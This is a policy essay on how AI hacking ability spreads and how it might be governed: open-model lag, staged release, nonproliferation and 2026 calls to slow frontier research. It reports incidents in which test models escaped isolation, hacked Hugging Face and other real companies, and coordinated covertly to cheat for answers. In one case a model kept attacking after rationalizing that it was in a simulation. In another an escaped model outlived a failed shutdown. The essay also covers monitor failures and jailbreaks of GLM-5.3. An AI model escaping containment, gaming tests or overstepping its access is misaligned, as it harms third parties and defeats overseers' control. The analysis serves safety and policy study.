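| Raschka, December | Amazon Ergo (United States) | General | 6 months |

Estimates of how far open models lag behind the frontier range from three to seven months. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier on cyber tasks than in general, but Epoch AI's figures suggest the gap is larger on cyber tasks.

Which model ranks higher at hacking can depend on the test. On CyberGym, a benchmark in which models look for known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). It trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically on cyber tasks. A company that is months behind overall can therefore catch up sooner in one skill by training for it.

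The lag also grows between open-model releases. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after a closed model had reached the same score. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the gap was 93 days. Raschka counts from the closed model's public release, but companies may have had equally good private models before then. Defenders benefit from that earlier period only if the company lets them use the model or warns them.

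Attackers can become more dangerous even if they stay equally far behind the frontier. On 8 December, the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap on cyber had broadly held since July. But the open model now matched a closed model from June on three new ranges with stronger defences than the institute's older ones, though neither completed the hardest range. Attackers were still about five months behind, but the closed model they trailed was much better than earlier ones.

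If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra's result on Zero Energy sometime between about March and June 2027. Open developers might take longer to match such a large jump, though Kimi K3.1 Pro's result suggests they did not take unusually long to match the jumps of spring 2026.

### Controlled release

A company can release a new model to defenders first, or only to vetted users. This controlled release is a compromise between open publication and limits on research, because the company can train whatever it likes but decides who may use the result.

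OpenAI tried an early form of limiting access with GPT-2 because it feared the model would be used for disinformation. In February 2019 it announced the model but published only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two researchers from Brown University had trained and published a copy, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The staged release gave defenders at most nine months, and they could do little with that time because there was no specific flaw to fix in the public's ability to recognise fake text.

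In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*). This gave defenders a clearer job, which was to repair those flaws before attackers had a similar model, so that attackers couldn't use them against up-to-date systems.

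The head start lasted about five months at most. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, and Fasano and colleagues found that it too could build complete attacks by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but failed against Claude. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's researchers met no refusals when they used GLM-5.3 to attack browsers.

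After defenders find a flaw, the software maker also has to write a patch and users have to install it. Suppose an equivalent open model appears 150 days after defenders get the closed one, and a hospital takes 90 days to install a patch. The hospital is protected in time only if the defenders find the flaw and the software maker publishes a patch within the first 60 days. The patch may itself help attackers, as the Firefox experiments showed. Ament and colleagues therefore recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready for users, and then shipping them faster.

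Controlled release also depends on choosing the right defenders. In April, the National Security Agency had access to Mythos Preview, but CISA, the agency that helps protect American civilian networks, did not (Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*). Saxe complained that access rules had kept defenders from using the best model just as attackers were getting a good open one. AI companies are unlikely to give a small hospital access, so it depends on the makers of its software having access.

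Z.ai made a smaller attempt at the same thing. It gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners and delayed the public release of its weights by two weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to stay registered for as long as they use the models most capable of exploiting flaws (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). Two weeks is long enough to repair a few urgent flaws, but not for hospitals to install the repairs. A registration requirement remains effective for as long as no equivalent model is freely available.

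Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, called Glasswing an emergency response that does not resolve the underlying problem. Power, water and healthcare companies have strong short-term incentives to connect everything to the internet and put off security, and early access to a model won't change those incentives.

### Blocking unsafe releases

A government could go further and forbid a company to release a model that fails a safety test. The voluntary American review set up in June 2026 gives officials an early look at models but no power to block their release. A ban could prevent companies from publishing dangerous weights, the one step nobody can reverse.

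Officials would need a definition of "dangerous", and OpenAI has one for its own models. It rates a model "Critical" if, without human help, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when told only the goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating and released it anyway, with safeguards. A regulator could reasonably accept such a release if users can reach the model only through an interface. For an open-weight model, the regulator would have to judge what the model can do with its safeguards removed.

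Limiting access is harder across national borders. Judging by Raschka's figures, a US ban on open-weight models of this strength in the autumn of 2026 would have stopped Amazon Ergo, which was six months behind the frontier, but not the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was three months behind. American defenders would have lost a model they could run privately, and attackers could still have used Kimi, the stronger of the two. Mozilla, which supports open models, says Washington debated a ban in the summer and decided against it.

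An agreement would be far more effective if it included China, because the companies that publish the most capable weights are Chinese. It could start by having all leading developers wait six extra months before publishing weights, which would roughly double the buffer without requiring anyone to stop training.

A commentary in Lawfare takes the opposite view, that governments can't keep dangerous models from criminals. It recommends that they prepare for a world in which everyone can run a Mythos 5-level model on a desktop computer, and put more effort into security than into guardrails and export bans.

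### The case for nonproliferation

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that governments should try to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from some people. They compare AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technology, and worry mainly about terrorists and small hostile states that might use it to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. They argue that rival great powers all want to prevent this, despite their many disagreements.

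They propose three kinds of control. Governments would track advanced chips, as they track enriched uranium, to stop smugglers from supplying hostile groups. AI companies would protect the weights of their best models from theft. They would also screen requests for signs of malicious use, much as companies that synthesize DNA can check orders for parts of known viruses.

Toner accepts that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that a single success might kill thousands of people or more. But she thinks making these controls permanent would be oppressive and ineffective. She asks readers to imagine the amount of uranium needed for a bomb steadily shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching mines and enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Chip controls would face the same difficulty,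 since they can affect who builds a cluster of 100,000 chips but not who puts eight in a basement.

Kapoor and Narayanan add that nonproliferation is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they warn that one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the whole system, and that the damage would be worse if governments had relied on the controls and neglected their defences. They also expect the work never to end, because each new digital technology with dangerous uses would bring demands for new controls, whereas the nuclear regime did not need rebuilding every few years.

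These replies are most convincing against trying to stop a capability from ever spreading. The same controls look better as ways to lengthen the buffer. If chip controls tripled what a follower had to pay to match a leading model, and costs were falling tenfold a year, they would add almost six months by the formula above. Securing the weights matters even more in one respect, because a theft could end the buffer the day it happened.

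Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the delay matters much. They describe chip export controls as a modest measure, but far less effective at keeping dangerous capabilities from the public, because open models and interfaces make those capabilities available within a few months at most. If nonproliferation can delay access only that long, they say, preparing for when the delay ends should come first.

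Toner suspects that many supporters of nonproliferation want something close to her position. When she presses them, they often mean holding back open releases for a year or two, or stopping China from stealing American models. They are also at least as worried about losing control of AI as about misuse, and expect progress so fast that a short delay would cover the most dangerous period. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, however, propose lasting controls aimed at misuse.

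Whether limiting access is worthwhile also depends on the kind of attack. Even an imperfect barrier to biological weapons may justify major sacrifices, because preventing one attack could save thousands of lives. Such controls are poorly suited to stopping an ordinary ransomware gang, which needs far less than the best model, can run an open one for a few dollars, and usually has thousands of badly protected victims to choose from. Delaying the gang's access to the next model by a few months would help those victims only if somebody used the time to fix their systems.

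## Harm caused during research, testing and internal use

In 2026, four leading developers disclosed that models under test had broken into the systems of real companies that had not agreed to take part. These incidents count against the strong claim's last premise, that research itself harms no outsiders. The premise rests on the pattern in every attack described so far, in which a person chose the victims and used a model against them. If a model were dangerous only when someone misused it, a model that never left the laboratory should be safe.

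### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Each of the test's 898 tasks required a model to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI left off the safeguards that protect its public products and relied on isolating the models from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got around this isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of the test's answers.

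Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Many copies were working on separate tasks, but they found a way to leave each other messages and began to divide up the work. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Most of the copies had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they wrongly expected the marking to require more. The intrusion did not improve their scores.

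The models obtained some private data from Hugging Face and gained administrator-level control of several groups of its computers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test. OpenAI (2026) also found that the models had used other people's accounts on four other online services.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and blamed the models' behaviour, its own security and its slow response. The trouble had begun during training, before the hacking test. In late May, one team saw a model reach the internet without permission, but the staff who dealt with a related outage in July did not understand what had caused it. OpenAI had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security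 team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Tests with an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found break-ins at three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January. In all four, a model was supposed to attack a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the exercises gave them access.

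| Model | Who was affected | How the model responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Third parties whose systems it entered after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |
| Opus 4.7 | A company with the same name as the fictional target; the model copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
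| Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed a malicious program it had published, including one at a security company | Argued that it was in a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | A company whose application it broke into after scanning about 9,000 targets | Eventually recognised that the target was real and stopped |

The two organisations that Anthropic was first able to reach had not noticed anything.

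In July Anthropic mostly blamed the faulty test rather than the models, calling the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By September Anthropic (2026) had changed its mind and admitted that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about being in a simulation. It now identified two faults in the models' behaviour. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep working on a task even when this might do harm.

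Anthropic's researchers tested this by replaying parts of the runs with altered evidence. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when they strengthened the evidence that the systems were real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. The research model had stopped in the original run but carried on in most of the replays, so it may have stopped the first time by chance. Anthropic also found that the misconduct was limited, in that each model worked alone, kept to its assigned task and did not try to hide what it did.

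Meta and Google had similar accidents with the same testing firm, Irregular. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that an error by Irregular gave a Meta model internet access during a hacking test, and that the model broke into another company. Meta said the model had not escaped a sealed environment or carried out a sophisticated attack.

In May, Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems by guessing passwords or using ones it found online, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Google said the model stopped each time it identified the company as real, and it reportedly took no information (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026). Google told the three companies and concluded that developers must train powerful models to act responsibly.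 The public learned of the case only through a newspaper report in September, although Irregular says it had notified the developers in late July.

### How much harm the incidents did

Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review, or about one in 23,500, led to a break-in. A later search of roughly 481 million records found no other cases as serious as the four Anthropic already knew about. Serious incidents therefore seem rare, but developers run so many tests that they will recur.

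Less serious misbehaviour is much more common. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September. Most had no known effect in the real world, and some came from tests designed to make a model misbehave. But OpenAI's agents had also posted online 53 images from ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website. In other cases, they exceeded their instructions while gathering information from US government sites, though they apparently disclosed nothing that wasn't already public (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

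The known damage is tiny compared with the billions of dollars lost to fraud each year. It might have been greater if the models had been pursuing something other than test answers, since administrator-level control would also have let them disrupt Hugging Face's service. Better security by the victims would have prevented some of the harm. Anthropic's models mostly used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, which ordinary security practice is meant to stop. Hugging Face had less chance to prevent its break-in because OpenAI's models exploited previously unknown flaws.

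### Internal use and stolen models

An unreleased model can affect outsiders through internal use as well as through tests. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* notes that leading models spend months inside the company before release. Employees may use them for real work during that time. A coding agent with access to the company's main systems could delete customers' records or introduce a flaw into a product that millions of people use.

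There is less public evidence of harm from ordinary internal work than from tests. But the Hugging Face case shows what a model might reach inside a developer's systems. A week after the break-in, OpenAI's models gained full control of a group of the company's research computers. OpenAI says this did not affect customer data or its products.

A model can be more dangerous before release than afterwards, because developers often test it without the safeguards they will later add. When OpenAI repeated its hacking test with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic likewise found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. Companies also keep some models that they deliberately made dangerous in order to study them, according to *Closing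 the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting internal models.

A model can also be stolen before release. A developer that decides never to release a dangerous model still has to keep spies and criminals from copying it, and rules that apply only after release don't help with that.

### The argument for earlier rules

In October 2026 Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, argued that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases (Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*). The Hugging Face case strongly supports this argument. A law that applied only to released models would not have covered the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had no plans to release it.

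Such a law could also cover a smaller share of frontier models over time. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports a debate inside both companies about whether to stop releasing their most powerful models and use them only internally. That would keep the models away from criminals, but an Anthropic spokesperson warned that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Some newer laws cover internal use, though mostly by requiring companies to assess and report its risks.

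Toh's principle is compatible with letting companies train whatever they like, provided they handle it safely. David Janků of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wants governments to intervene earlier. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before development* proposes that governments define which systems are too risky to build and demand safety guarantees before development starts. Janků gives three main reasons why testing a finished model before release is not enough. Some dangerous abilities may become apparent only after release. A sufficiently capable model might recognise that it is being tested and behave well only during the test. And a dangerous model already exists when it is tested, so someone could steal it or release it by accident.

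Janků's proposal would require officials to judge a model before anyone had trained it. Anthropic had finished models to examine, yet its usual checks did not show that Mythos 5 would behave so badly. A regulator with only a training plan could easily ban a harmless project or approve a dangerous one. The proposal is therefore easier to apply to a clearly defined kind of experiment, such as deliberately training a model to attack networks, than to general-purpose models.

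In *If it's not safe for the public*, Jacob Brinton suggests a simpler rule, that companies should use only publicly released models for their own research. This would let outsiders see what the companies are working with. It would also restrict frontier research directly, because developers could no longer use their best models to help build the next ones. But it would not have prevented the summer's break-ins, since a company has to test a model before releasing it. The rule might also encourage companies to release models sooner than they should.

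### The comparison with biology

Supporters of the strong claim can reply that the summer's incidents were failures of containment and care. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called the Hugging Face case "more of a containment story than an attacker story" (McKerchar (2026)). On this view, whether a model can do damage still depends on basic computer security. In the cases involving Irregular, someone had left open a connection that should have been closed. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended, and Irregular says it has fixed the known problems.

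Biologists match their precautions to the danger of the microbe. They can study harmless bacteria on an ordinary laboratory bench, but they must study Ebola in a sealed laboratory with protective suits and strict procedures. If a microbe escapes, the usual response is to find out what went wrong and improve the laboratory, while scientists remain free to study the disease. AI developers could likewise match the isolation of each experiment to the model's abilities, watch it closely and report accidents. They would then not need to limit what anyone studies. A limit could even do harm, because researchers have to experiment on capable models to learn how to make them behave better.

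AI should be easier to contain than a virus in one respect. An escaped virus copies itself, and nobody can recall the copies. A model that enters another company's network normally keeps running on its developer's computers, so the developer can switch it off unless the model's weights have also got out.

In other respects, biological research is easier to contain. OpenAI's models found previously unknown flaws in the software that was supposed to confine them, whereas a virus does not search for gaps in a laboratory's walls. Biologists also usually know which microbe they are handling and can choose the right precautions in advance, while AI developers often discover what a new model can do only by running the tests that need containing.

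Biology has used funding limits as well as containment. From 2014 to 2017, the US government stopped funding certain experiments that might have made influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to people. The comparison with biology therefore supports laboratory rules for most research, but doesn't rule out limits on a few especially dangerous experiments.

Rules about how to run an experiment, such as a duty to isolate a model, do have one advantage over secrecy, because they leave scientists free to publish what they learn. Withholding papers can itself reveal that research is important. Before the United States began its atomic bomb project in earnest, the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to hold back papers on nuclear fission. Soviet physicists noticed the missing papers and took their absence as confirmation that nuclear weapons were a serious possibility (Issues in Science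 and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*).

### Whether better containment has worked

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its models, restricted their internet access and expanded its monitoring. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that these measures were insufficient. On 20 September, an internal research model escaped a restricted environment during training (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026).

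The monitoring system flagged the escape within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). In August OpenAI had said its staff should pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a severe alert was false. If staff had received this alert immediately and applied that rule, they would have stopped the model after about 45 minutes instead of two hours and 45 minutes. After the escape, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for the second time in three months.

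Supporters of laboratory rules can rightly point out that the monitor worked and that engineers can repair a shutdown switch. Critics can rightly answer that OpenAI had strong reasons to get this right after July and still failed within about ten weeks. Each known failure has a plausible remedy, but the developers have often found it only after the failure. Finding remedies this late is tolerable while the damage is small, but much less so if the next failure could shut down a hospital.

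Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor on its incidents. New monitors that watch a model live and block dangerous actions reliably caught the behaviour. But others that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

Developers can also train models to behave better when containment fails. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. This is a clear improvement, but 30% is still far too high for a model that might reach a real network.

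Isolation does not help when a test requires internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online. A strict isolation rule would have prevented this by forbidding the test. But testers need to learn how a model behaves on the internet before the public uses it there, so they would have to rely more on monitoring and on the model's own restraint.

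### Is a safety duty a restriction?

A duty to isolate, monitor and report leaves researchers free to choose what they study, but it restricts research if it delays the training of the most capable models. Safety measures do cause such delays. OpenAI reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research" after the Hugging Face incident. In August its largest planned training run was still on hold, while smaller experiments continued. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve its security.

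Whether a safety condition stops research depends largely on whether developers know how to meet it. They can disconnect a test from the internet and check that the connection is closed, which takes some time and money but lets the research go ahead. Nobody yet knows how to prove that a new model will behave well if its containment fails. Anthropic describes designing tests that reliably predict how a model will act in real use as an open problem. A law that required such proof before training would stop frontier research until somebody solved that problem, even if legislators called it a safety condition.

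A duty to report incidents delays research very little and can help uncover other incidents. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure and by the following day had found three previously unnoticed intrusions. Irregular then alerted the other developers. However, developers cannot report intrusions they have not noticed. Anthropic's January intrusion went undiscovered until August, so a duty to report would have achieved little unless developers were also required to monitor for incidents.

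Supporters of the strong claim can accept all three duties, but they must then weaken their premise to say that research will do little harm if developers follow enforceable safety rules, rather than that it harms no outsiders. This position is reasonable, but it depends on containment improving as fast as the models do, and OpenAI's second escape is evidence that it might not.

### Small projects and powerful models

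These duties need not burden ordinary academic research. A student who trains a small model to classify galaxies doesn't need a sealed network, because the model couldn't break into anything. OpenAI already requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests models that use tools and are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it applies wider monitoring to its stronger Astra models. A legislature could adopt a similar threshold based on what a model can do.

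The amount of computation used in training would be a poor threshold for this purpose, because the summer's accidents happened when people ran models, and those people had not always trained them. Irregular, for example, is a testing firm, not a frontier developer. A university team could make the same mistake by downloading a powerful open-weight model, removing its safeguards and giving it hacking tools on a badly isolated network. It would make sense to require that team to check the isolation and have someone watch the experiment, even if it had never trained a model. Researchers studying the mathematics of small neural networks would need no extra precautions.

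OpenAI expects open models to soon match the abilities behind the Hugging Face incident. More university experiments will then need containment, including in departments that have never had to consider it. Governments could pay for shared, well-isolated facilities so that small teams can run dangerous tests without building their own secure laboratories.

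## Whether slowing frontier research helps or hinders defence

Containment rules change how a company runs its experiments but usually let the research go ahead. Some people would go further and have the most capable models improve more slowly, and in 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies agreed. Ordinary fraud and propaganda played little part in their reasoning, and it isn't obvious that a slowdown would help people defend against them.

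### The 2023 letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the open letter that Ng and LeCun opposed. More than 31,000 people eventually signed the letter, which called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Its argument rests on four questions, beginning with "Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth?" The others concern lost jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and loss of control over civilisation; the letter does not mention cyberattacks.

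The signatories wrote that they wanted to step back from the race to build ever-larger models, not to pause AI development in general. A company could have kept selling GPT-4 and making it more reliable. The proposal would have had very little effect on propaganda, since text from the older GPT-3 was already nearly as persuasive as real propaganda.

Besides the pause, the signatories asked for watermarks and provenance systems to distinguish real material from synthetic, ways to track leaked models, and liability when AI causes harm. Most of these measures take effect when AI is used, and governments could have adopted them without a pause. The best-known call to halt training therefore included much of what supporters of the weak claim recommend against propaganda.

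### The calls to slow down in 2026

The idea returned in July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would need, such as ways to verify that every company is keeping to it, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

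Their main reason was that AI may soon automate AI research, so that models improve faster than people can understand or control them. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the full text, which mentions neither cyberattacks nor disinformation but lists the need to "develop security measures" among the reasons for buying time. Some signatories were more specific in their own comments. Micah Carroll of OpenAI expected new models every couple of weeks that would significantly increase the consequences of both misuse and misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

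The signatories were a small minority of their companies' staff. By one count, which estimated staff numbers from LinkedIn, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. A much larger share of senior researchers had signed.

In September Amodei went further and called for a slowdown now in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He lists misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism among AI's risks, but says two other things changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown how a group of misaligned agents could behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

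Cyberattacks are therefore central to his case, but he mainly means attacks that no person ordered. Better banking rules or arrests of criminals would not prevent these attacks. Patching software would still help, because a rogue agent, like a criminal, needs a weakness to exploit.

Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, democratic countries would coordinate safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei stressed that companies would keep training models. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because models could not yet act as agents or carry out serious cyberattacks, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He now thinks an extra year or two could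 greatly reduce the danger.

OpenAI had taken a similar position a few days earlier. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and for mandatory federal safety rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said the company would not wait for Congress. It had begun writing "safety cases", documents arguing that a project is safe enough to proceed, before training runs likely to produce a large jump in ability (Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026). He accepted that such measures have significant downsides and that progress should be slower than it could be, but thought the trade-off well worthwhile (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026).

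In its argument, OpenAI presents cyberattacks mainly as a reason to hurry and does not discuss disinformation. Lehane cites the company's president, Greg Brockman, on a "defenders window" in which frontier AI can help people strengthen important systems before the same abilities are widespread among attackers. On this view, defenders need today's best model soon. Lehane also warns against turning safety rules for the frontier into rules against open-weight models, partly because those models are useful in cybersecurity.

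### The refusals

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejected a coordinated slowdown three days after Amodei's essay appeared. Zuckerberg (2026) argued that each company already has good reasons to move at a safe pace, because people won't want agents that fail to do what they ask. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that companies also face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. Meta had delayed its agent, Muse, for several months to work on safety and security, without asking competitors to do the same.

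The argument about customers is a good one for misalignment but not for misuse, because a fraudster also wants an agent that does what it is told, and the person who needs protection from that agent is not the customer. Liability can protect outsiders, but a hospital that had been attacked, for example, would first have to show whose model the intruder used. That could be very hard if the attacker ran an open-weight model, because no company would have a record of the attack.

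Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, made a similar argument. He said that a company that finds its product unsafe should pause and fix it, but that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can". He called the choice between speed and safety a false one (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Nvidia sells the chips used to train these models, so a slowdown could reduce its sales. A slowdown that applied to everyone could also protect the lead of the companies that asked for it.

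### An indefinite pause

In November, Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. His earlier proposal with Schmidt and Wang had concentrated on keeping dangerous capabilities from hostile groups. He told *The New York Times*'s DealBook Summit that he used to prefer narrow technical rules but that AI companies had blocked them for years. Under his plan, companies could still sell access to their existing models while they fixed jailbreaks, made the models more secure, and helped to patch critical infrastructure (Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*).

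He would exempt narrow models, such as those that predict protein shapes or imitate voices. Exempting voice models shows that he isn't trying to prevent ordinary fraud, since criminals use them to impersonate relatives and executives.

Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". The surveillance needed would depend on how long the pause lasted. At first a regulator would have to watch only the few companies with enough chips for the largest training runs. But suppose better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given ability by two-thirds each year. After three years, a run just below the pause's limit on computation could produce a model that would have taken 27 times as much computation when the pause began. The regulator would have to lower the limit and watch far more people,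 or accept that models were improving despite the pause. Hodak's objection is therefore strong against an indefinite pause but much weaker against a delay of a year or two.

In the same month, Amodei (2026) also rejected a pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Amodei instead proposed legislation combining risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators with speed limits on AI that improves itself. He also expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against misused AI.

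| Who | Position | Cyberattacks | Disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 | Pause for at least six months | Not mentioned | A reason to pause |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Prepare the tools for a slowdown | Not named, though "security measures" are one use of the time | Not mentioned |
| Amodei, September | Slow down together | A reason to slow down, mainly because of attacks by rogue AI | Not one of his two reasons |
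| Lehane for OpenAI, September | Slow or stop when safeguards fall short | A reason to equip defenders quickly | Not mentioned |
| Zuckerberg, September | Each company sets its own pace | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Huang, September | Fix unsafe products, otherwise go fast | Not among his reported reasons | Not among his reported reasons |
| Hendrycks, November | Pause the largest training runs indefinitely | Companies would help patch infrastructure during the pause | Not among the tasks he listed |
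| Hodak, November | No ban on training | His reported objection concerns surveillance | His reported objection concerns surveillance |

In 2023, people argued for stopping frontier AI research partly because of propaganda. By 2026, propaganda hardly featured in the argument, which centred on cyberattacks. This shift fits the evidence reasonably well, because better models have added little to written propaganda since 2020 but have greatly increased what an AI agent can do to a computer network.

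### Who gains time

Amodei wants extra time mostly so that developers can learn to make models behave as intended. A slowdown might also give defenders more time, but only if it delays the models that attackers use.

Suppose open-weight models are five months behind the best closed ones, which is within the range of recent estimates. Suppose also that closed models would reach a given ability six months from now at the present pace. The table shows when each kind of model would reach it, and the last column gives the adaptation buffer.

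| Situation | Closed model | Open-weight model | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | Month 6 | Month 11 | 5 months |
| Only closed developers slow to half speed | Month 12 | Month 11 | None |
| Everyone slows to half speed | Month 12 | Month 22 | 10 months |

If everyone slows down, defenders get the ability six months later than they would have, but ordinary attackers get it eleven months later. If only the companies with closed models slow down, defenders lose their head start because attackers still get the ability as soon as they would have anyway. The second row assumes that open developers can maintain their pace alone. To the extent that they rely on distilling closed models, they would slow down too, bringing the result closer to the third row.

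This gave the employees one reason to ask for international tools instead of promising to slow down themselves. They also had a commercial reason. As Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains, no company thinks it can slow down alone without falling behind. Amodei asked for an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that American companies could slow down together. But even a perfect agreement among them would leave out Chinese developers of open-weight models, so his third step matters more than his second for defence against ordinary attackers.

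During a slowdown in frontier research, attackers would keep the open models they already have and could go on improving the tools around them. A slowdown would therefore limit how much worse attacks become, but it would not reduce the attacks that are already possible.

### What defenders would go without

A slowdown would also delay the models that find and repair flaws, which would hurt some defenders more than others. A large software maker can run a new model on its code within days, and each repair protects all its customers. If the organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing had received their model six months later, many of the flaws they found would have gone unrepaired for longer.

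A small hospital would lose much less from a slowdown, because its main difficulty is installing software fixes that already exist. It would benefit more from a model that could test and install updates safely without expert help, though a slowdown would delay that too. Such hospitals therefore have the most to gain from the extra time, but only if someone uses it to help them install overdue updates.

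Defenders could do a great deal with existing models. At a conference in September, Amodei said that companies were using perhaps 5% or 10% of the value AI could already provide. His figure is a guess about business in general, but the point seems to apply to security. Other organisations could test their networks with current frontier models, as Britain's government did.

Banks and platforms would lose little from a slowdown, because checking payees and removing fake accounts don't require a frontier model. The argument that a slowdown would weaken defenders is therefore strong for software makers but weak for most people who fight fraud and influence operations.

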